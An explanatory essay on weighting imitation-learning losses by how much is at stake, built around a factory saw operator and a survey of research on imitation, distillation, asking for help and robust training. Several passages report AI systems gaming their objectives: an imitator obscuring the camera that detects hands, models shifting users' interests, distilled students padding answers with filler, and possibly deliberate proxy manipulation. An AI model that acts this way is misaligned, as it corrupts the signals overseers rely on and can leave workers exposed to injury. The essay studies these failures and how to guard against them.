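Shutting down is at least safe, but an imitator that blocked the camera that detects hands would make critical situations look routine. Those situations would get a weight of 1 even with a hand near the blade. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of causal failure metric manipulation, as when a teacher alters grades.

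#### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms act on such incentives. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces future errors. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this, because each update was based only on the current error. Models trained with population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst models in a group with copies of the best, often did.

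They found similar behaviour in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training led to faster and larger changes in users' interests. Moving the models between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its earlier influence, fixed the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

This matters even for an employer who trains only on fixed recordings. Suppose he trains ten imitators, lets each run a machine for a month and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error. If one of them avoids critical situations or obscures the camera, he is more likely to keep it, even though no gradient favoured that behaviour during training. He could avoid this by comparing the imitators on the same recordings.

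#### Evidence from imitation without stakes weights

Several studies have found that imitators exploit objectives that depend on their own behaviour, even without stakes weights. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network estimates whether an action came from the expert, and the imitator is rewarded for actions that look like the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that the sign of this reward can matter more than the resemblance. If the reward is always positive, the imitator can get more reward by going round in circles than by finishing the task. The paper implies that, with a typical discount of 1% per step, alternating between expert and non-expert actions forever is worth about 50 times as much as taking the final step. If the reward is always negative, the imitator benefits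 from ending the task quickly, even by opening the wrong door. Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can be positive or negative, which did better in tasks that could end in more than one way.

Language models can exploit length in a similar way. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token by how much more likely the teacher was to write it than the student was. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs in which the average score rose while accuracy fell. Some students padded wrong answers with filler. For example, an answer of 100 tokens with a total score of −10 has an average of −0.1, and adding 900 tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.01. Other students wrote a high-scoring opening and then stopped before the difficult part. Limiting extreme token scores prevented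 both problems in the paper's experiments.

Matching a demonstrator in each situation also doesn't guarantee that the situations are sensible. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes students that get stuck repeating themselves. Given the same repetitive text, the teacher would also continue the loop, so their predictions match and the student gets no signal to escape. A high stakes weight would add little there, because it would multiply a misfit that is already close to zero.

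#### Adversaries

All these failures can arise without anyone intending them, but in an adversarial failure, someone exploits the weights for their own ends. If an employer pays labellers for each critical situation they find, the labellers may start to report hands near the blade that aren't there, much like the people who bred cobras for the bounty. The operator might also learn which situations have high weights and be careful only in those. A sufficiently capable model could do something similar. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but they considered it plausible that later models would, and warned that their formulas might then stop working.

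A fixed set of recordings protects here too, as long as people made them before anyone chose the weights. It doesn't protect against dishonest labels.

### Are equal weights neutral?

Defenders of stakes weighting can reply that equal weights are also a choice. In Neth's example, someone's true values are a weighted sum of two features. If they don't know the weights, they might add the features together, and Neth counts this unweighted sum as a proxy. Ordinary log loss similarly gives a second of idling the same weight as a second with a hand near the blade.

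How often a context occurs in the data also depends on people's decisions. Suppose the employer saves disk space by keeping only one in ten of the routine recordings. In the stop-button example, this has the same effect on the expected loss as weighting critical situations by 10. The imitator's stopping rate rises from 5.9% to 13.3%, even though the employer wasn't making a judgment about the value of fingers.

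For language models, the equivalent decisions include which websites to use, how to remove duplicates and how to divide text into tokens. Tokenisation has a less direct effect than the others. Splitting a word into three tokens doesn't by itself change the log loss of a whole text, because the probabilities of the pieces multiply to give the probability of the word. But if the developer averages the loss over the tokens in each example, the same warning gets less weight in an example with more tokens. Tokenisation can also affect comparisons between models. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when teacher and student divide text differently, scoring token by token can penalise answers with the correct meaning.

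One can object that these decisions don't encode a theory of value. The employer deleted the recordings to save space, so the effect on the imitator is an accident, and he can correct it by restoring the original frequencies. A stakes weight deliberately expresses someone's view of what matters, including that person's blind spots and interests. The errors do have different sources, and deliberate bias is less likely when no one sets a weight. But the bound on S depends only on the ratio of stakes to weights, so an accidental error in that ratio is as harmful as an intentional one of the same size.

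Equal weights are still neutral in a precise sense. Suppose we know only that the stakes in each context are between 1 and 1,000, and that the recordings reflect how often each context will occur. If the largest weight is k times the smallest, R could be as high as 1,000k, because the stakes might be 1,000 where the weight is smallest and 1 where it is largest. Equal weights make k equal to 1, which keeps this maximum as low as possible. Someone who had no idea which contexts mattered would have no reason to use unequal weights.

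Most employers know more than that. Suppose everyone agrees that the stakes are between 100 and 1,000 when a hand is near the blade, and between 1 and 10 otherwise. Weighting these situations 100 to 1 then guarantees an R of at most 10, whereas equal weights could have an R of 1,000. Choosing the weights requires a value judgement, but a much smaller one than writing a reward. With 20 kinds of situation and 10 possible actions, a reward needs up to 200 numbers, while context weights need 20. The weights also specify only where accuracy matters, and the operator's behaviour still determines what the imitator should do. So the objection that stakes weighting brings back value specification is much stronger against outcome weights, which do affect what the imitator should do.

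The case for leaving the loss unweighted is also stronger when people disagree about the stakes. Suppose the employer gives situations that could damage the machine 100 times the weight of those that could injure a worker, and the workers would reverse the weights. By the workers' standard, his weights have an R of 10,000, while equal weights would have an R of 100 by either standard. The workers would have a better guarantee if he had not weighted the loss.

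## How else can high-stakes cases be protected?

The disagreement between the employer and the workers matters only because the imitator makes errors, so the most direct protection is to reduce those errors in dangerous situations.

### Better inputs and new demonstrations

Some of the earlier examples have an obvious fix, such as adding a microphone or giving the temperature model the square of the temperature. The employer can make these fixes without putting a number on the stakes, but he does have to know what is missing and decide which sensors are worth paying for.

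If the model lacks examples, the employer can record more. Ten copies of an old recording affect the expected loss just as ten new recordings of the same situation would, but only the new ones add information. Suppose the operator stops the machine 90% of the time when the guard slips, and the employer has four recordings of this. An estimate of her stopping rate from these recordings has a typical error of 15 percentage points, and copying each one ten times doesn't reduce it. With 40 separate recordings, the typical error is below 5 points. There is also a 66% chance that she stops the machine in all four original recordings, in which case the copies would contain no lapses either.

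Collecting more recordings of critical situations can also partly replace weighting them. Suppose an employer has 100 recordings of critical situations, each with a weight of 1,000, and 9,900 of routine ones, each with a weight of 1. If he increases the critical recordings to 1,000 and weights each by 100, their total weight stays the same, but the effective sample size of the whole set rises from 121 to about 1,207.

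He could collect these recordings in drills, by loosening the guard and recording whatever the operator does, but only for dangers he has thought of. If he kept only the drills in which she stopped the machine, he would be applying an outcome weight. She may also be more alert in a drill than at the end of a long shift, and the model would then learn from a more careful demonstrator than the one it replaces.

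Running the imitator can reveal some of the situations missing from its training data. In a method called DAgger, the imitator runs for a while, the demonstrator shows what she would have done in the situations it reached, and the developer adds her answers to the training data. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this in simulation, with optimisation programs as the experts. Over 400 rounds of ten episodes each, DAgger led to lower average costs than learning without interaction from the same number of episodes. The gains eventually levelled off, probably because the data already covered most of the relevant situations. Interaction mattered most when the expert had full information. The imitator's mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but an imitator running a real machine could injure someone before the operator corrects it.

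### Applying the stakes when the imitator acts

The employer can also train on ordinary log loss and use a separate rule to turn the imitator's probabilities into actions. For example, the rule might stop the machine whenever the imitator predicts at least a 1% chance that the operator would stop it. The workers can see this threshold and object to it, and the employer can change it without retraining the model. Weighting by stakes after training, as this rule does, did well in the experiments with X-rays and photographs, although those models classified images and didn't copy anyone's actions.

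However, the rule now uses the stakes to choose actions, and whether it makes sense depends on why the operator's behaviour varies. Suppose the imitator predicts a 5% chance of a stop. If the operator stops whenever she hears the bearing grind, and the imitator can't hear it, 5% is the probability that the bearing is grinding. Stopping is sensible in that case if a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. But if she stops 5% of the time to stretch her back, the prediction is unrelated to danger, and the rule would keep the machine off all day.

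The employer can also multiply the imitator's probabilities by outcome weights and rescale them. This gives the tilted target if the imitator is perfect, but otherwise it magnifies the imitator's errors. Suppose the operator stops the machine 0.01% of the time and the imitator predicts 0.1%. A weight of 1,000 on stopping then gives a stopping rate of 50%, rather than the 9% a perfect imitator would give.

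The errors can even introduce actions that the operator would never take, which outcome weights in training can't do. An imitator gives almost every action some probability. If it gives running the motor backwards a one-in-a-million chance, a weight of a million makes that as likely as all other actions combined.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) addresses the same weakness in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from an imitator. It summarises the usual penalty as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". It proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action only the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to running the motor backwards, the imitator does too, and no weight can raise it. However, the plausible models may disagree so much that little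 or no probability remains for any action, and a person then has to step in.

A cruder safeguard is to let high stakes trigger only one action that the employer knows to be safe, such as shutting down. A badly chosen threshold could then stop the factory but couldn't make the motor run backwards. This works for a saw but not for a cooling pump, which is dangerous to stop.

### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

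Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn the leftover probability of a pessimistic imitator into a reason to ask for help. Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever she acts. At each decision, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps each one that has at least α times the combined probability of itself and the models above it.
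2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. It uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action herself.

For example, two models might remain on the list:

| | Stop | Run | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 95% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator | 5% | 40% | 55% |

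If model 1 is the true one, the imitator stops the machine in 5% of cases and the operator stops it in another 2.75% (55% × 5%). In general, as long as the true model stays on the list, asking with probability θ multiplies the chance of any action by at most 1 + θ. An action that the operator would never take therefore keeps a probability of zero. If she always stops the machine when the guard slips, the imitator will either stop it or ask her, even if it has never encountered a slipped guard and nobody has told it that protecting fingers is important.

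Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulated travel agency, where an employee picks the features of restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. The queries covered about 4% of the recommendations, since most steps required none.

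#### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantees are much weaker than this performance. Let w be the prior probability of the true model. The true model stays on the list throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If we cube the probability of asking at each decision and add up the results over all time, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this limit is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often. But with two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the limit is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, which would allow it to ask once a second for 150 million years. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that dependence on w is a weakness. They suggest having the demonstrator make every decision at first, which usually raises the probability of the true model before the imitator takes over.

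Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is unlikely with the imitator too. The event can be an action or a consequence, such as an injury. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one doesn't require a limit on how bad the event could be. They reason that people mostly keep the chance of devastating events well below 1%, so an event's rarity under the demonstrator gives some indication of the stakes. The demonstrator's habits then replace a stated weight, although the imitator will be just as cautious about harmless things she never does.

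The bound has little practical value for events that are merely rare. With the same numbers and 10,000 decisions, it rules anything out only for events whose probability is below about 10⁻³⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ with the operator in charge. The bound also doesn't apply if the true model drops off the list, which has a chance of up to 1%. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires an α of 10⁻⁸, which multiplies the limit on asking by 10¹².

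All of these results assume that the true model is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many contexts. In the stop-button example, if every possible model has a single stopping rate, then after enough recordings the remaining models all have rates near 5.9%. Their predictions for critical situations are nearly the same, so the imitator hardly ever asks, and it still lets the machine run in almost all of those situations. Asking can reveal disagreement among the models but not an error they share. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related limit for a learner whose expert can say how valuable any action would be in any situation. If the expert's policy isn't in the class of policies the learner considers, this advice doesn't improve the statistical guarantees.

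#### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) bases the decision to ask on how familiar a situation is. The agent predicts what its mentor would do, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks for help. Suppose the agent predicts that the mentor would let the machine run with a hand 10 cm from the blade, but in the closest case where the mentor did so, the hand was 30 cm away. If ε is 5 cm, the agent asks because the two situations differ by 20 cm.

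Their main assumption is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's action from a situation at distance d changes the probability of avoiding a catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L. A wrong prediction in a familiar situation therefore adds a risk of at most Lε, and R wrong predictions add at most LεR. By choosing a smaller ε for longer runs, Plaut and colleagues make both the total added risk and the share of decisions that require help shrink towards zero. They then extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor.

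The agent never observes the risks, so the guarantee holds for every measure of risk that satisfies the assumption. The employer doesn't have to state the stakes or even know L. But he does need a way to measure which situations are alike, and that similarity measure can hide a danger. For example, if it ignores sound, a grinding bearing looks the same as a healthy one.

The method also improves more slowly as the number of inputs grows. With T decisions and n inputs, both the added risk and the share of decisions that require help shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million decisions, this factor is 0.03 with one input but 0.53 with ten.

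Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is in the agent's policy class and that the mentor always does the same thing in the same situation. An operator who lets the machine run in 5% of critical situations violates the second assumption. One recorded lapse could make running the machine with a hand near the blade look familiar to the agent.

#### The cost of asking

A wide range of stakes can make asking much more expensive. For one algorithm and certain classes of models, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) shows that a sufficient number of expert queries grows as

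H³ × Q² / ε²,

where H is the number of decisions, Q is the limit on the value functions and ε is the permitted error (again leaving out logarithms). If the range of values is 1,000 times wider, the same permitted error could require a million times as many queries.

The employer can save the operator's time by having the machine ask only when the stakes are high. Cohen and colleagues mention experiments by Brown and others in which the imitator asked mostly when it estimated that more value was at risk. This requires judging the stakes, but an error there leads to too many or too few questions and doesn't change the operator's answers. The employer must also decide what the machine does while it waits for an answer, since a hand can reach the blade in less than a second.

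### Guarding against a range of weights

An employer who can't settle on one weight may be able to name a range. Distributionally robust training looks for the model that does best under the least favourable weights in the range. If W is the set of possible weights, it chooses the model that minimises

max over w in W of Σ f(x) × w(x) × [misfit in x].

The weights need a common scale. Suppose the weight on critical situations can range from 1 to 1,000, while the weight on routine ones is fixed at 1. Raising the critical weight can never reduce the sum, so the worst case is always 1,000, and the method amounts to training with that weight. The employer can avoid this by rescaling each set of weights to average 1 over the recordings, so that raising the weight on critical situations lowers the weight on routine ones.

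For the imitator with a single stopping rate, the results after rescaling are:

| Training | Stopping rate | Misfit if the critical weight is 1 | Misfit if it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 5.9% | 0.03 | 2.27 |
| Weight of 1,000 | 87% | 1.72 | 0.19 |
| Robust, weights from 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The robust imitator has the same misfit in both kinds of situation, so no choice of weights can make its result worse. But when the situations are weighted by their natural frequencies, its average misfit is 19 times that of the unweighted imitator.

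Training with a weight of 99 gives the same imitator, as does robust training with any range that includes 99, so the employer doesn't have to be precise about the ends of a wide range. But if he sets the upper end too low, the protection is weaker. With a range from 1 to 10, the stopping rate is only 13%, the same as with a weight of 10.

He also has to let the right weights vary. If the weight on loose sleeves is fixed at 1, robust training doesn't protect against a mistake there. Letting every weight vary would cover the dangers he forgot, but the imitator would then sacrifice average accuracy to prevent mistakes in situations that don't matter.

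Developers usually know only the loss in each context, not how much of it is misfit. Robust training that uses the loss can therefore focus on contexts where the operator is unpredictable. If she taps the gauge half the time, even a perfect copy has a loss of 0.69 nats there. This may be the largest loss in any context, but training can't reduce it. Robust training still keeps the operator as the target, as fixed context weights do.

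### Treating stated stakes as evidence

When an employer gives loose sleeves a weight of 1, he may have judged them harmless or never thought about them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to take this into account for rewards. They treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, which a robot should interpret in light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that

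P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(κ × V),

where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in that environment, by the true reward, and κ is higher for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

One test of the idea used a grid world, where a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, which is absent from the training map but covers 5% of the test map. Any reward for crossing lava would have led to the same behaviour during training, so the stated reward contains no information about how she values lava. The robot samples several possible true rewards and picks the route with the highest total when each step is given the lowest of those rewards. It entered lava much less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. Avoiding lava was harder when the reward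 used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied only rewards, but the reasoning also applies to context weights. Suppose the true stakes of a loose sleeve are equally likely to be 1 or 1,000, and the employer has given it a weight of 1. If no sleeve came loose in the recordings he used to check his weights, either weight would have looked equally good, so the probability that the stakes are 1,000 stays at 50%. If sleeves did come loose and the stakes were 1,000, he would probably have noticed that a weight of 1 worked badly. Suppose that, with such recordings, he would choose this weight 5% of the time if the stakes were 1,000 and 75% of the time if they were 1. His choice then lowers the probability that the stakes are 1,000 to about 6%.

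The weighted loss is proportional to the weights, so a developer who wants to minimise the expected loss can use the average weight. The average is about 500 if no sleeve came loose and 63 if some did. For rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that using the average ignores the uncertainty, so their robot plans for the worst case. For context weights, the average already gives considerable protection, because even a small chance of very high stakes raises it a lot.

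This helps only if the training data include recordings of loose sleeves. The employer might have checked his weights on one week of recordings and trained the imitator on a year's worth. If no sleeve came loose during that year, the new weight has no effect, and the uncertainty is more useful as a reason to stage a drill. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

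The method can also be too cautious. The robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and an imitator with limited capacity could lose accuracy elsewhere because harmless oddities had weights of 500. That figure comes from assuming that the stakes are either 1 or 1,000, so the prior depends on someone's judgement of the stakes. In their error model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make a reasonable attempt to state what they want and don't make systematic errors. An employer who consistently undervalues injuries doesn't fit this assumption.

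### Demonstrations that the model can copy

A demonstrator can also adapt to the imitator. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Paul Christiano describes a three-player game that arranges this. Hugh is a person who performs a task, Arthur is an AI system that learns to perform it, and Eva is another AI system that tries to tell their work apart. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. If the game succeeds, Hugh has found a way to do the task that Arthur can copy well enough to fool Eva.

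In the factory, the operator could wear ear protection and work from a screen that shows only what the model receives. Since she can't hear the bearing, she might stop the machine at a lower temperature to be safe. The model can then copy her without guessing what she heard, and she has already decided how much extra caution the missing information calls for. In the parked-van example, a driver who sees only the camera image and considers a missed danger ten times as bad as a needless stop would brake in every such scene. Copying her leads to less than half the average loss of braking at random as often as a driver with a full view would.

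The judgement of stakes comes from the demonstrator's behaviour, so nobody has to express it as a weight. The game also doesn't reward Arthur for results in the outside world, so Christiano considers a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely than with a system that maximises something.

The method works only for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way to move. Similarly, an operator who had to use one stopping rate for every situation might find no rate that was both safe and productive. The employer would at least learn that the model wasn't ready to replace the operator.

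Eva must be able to distinguish success from failure, and Hugh must understand how she can tell him from Arthur. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests letting Eva choose her model first, so that Hugh can inspect it before planning his demonstration. This requires Eva to anticipate how he will approach the task. Christiano adds that Hugh may need other AI systems to help him find behaviour that Arthur can copy.

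To reduce the work for people after training, Christiano would let Arthur make most decisions alone and call in Hugh occasionally, either at random or when another system suspects a mistake. Hugh would then choose his own action before Arthur's was carried out, and Eva would try to tell the two apart. Random checks would rarely happen when a guard has slipped. If Arthur differs from the operator only then, Eva will have almost no chance to notice, so the employer would still have to decide which dangerous situations to stage for the game.
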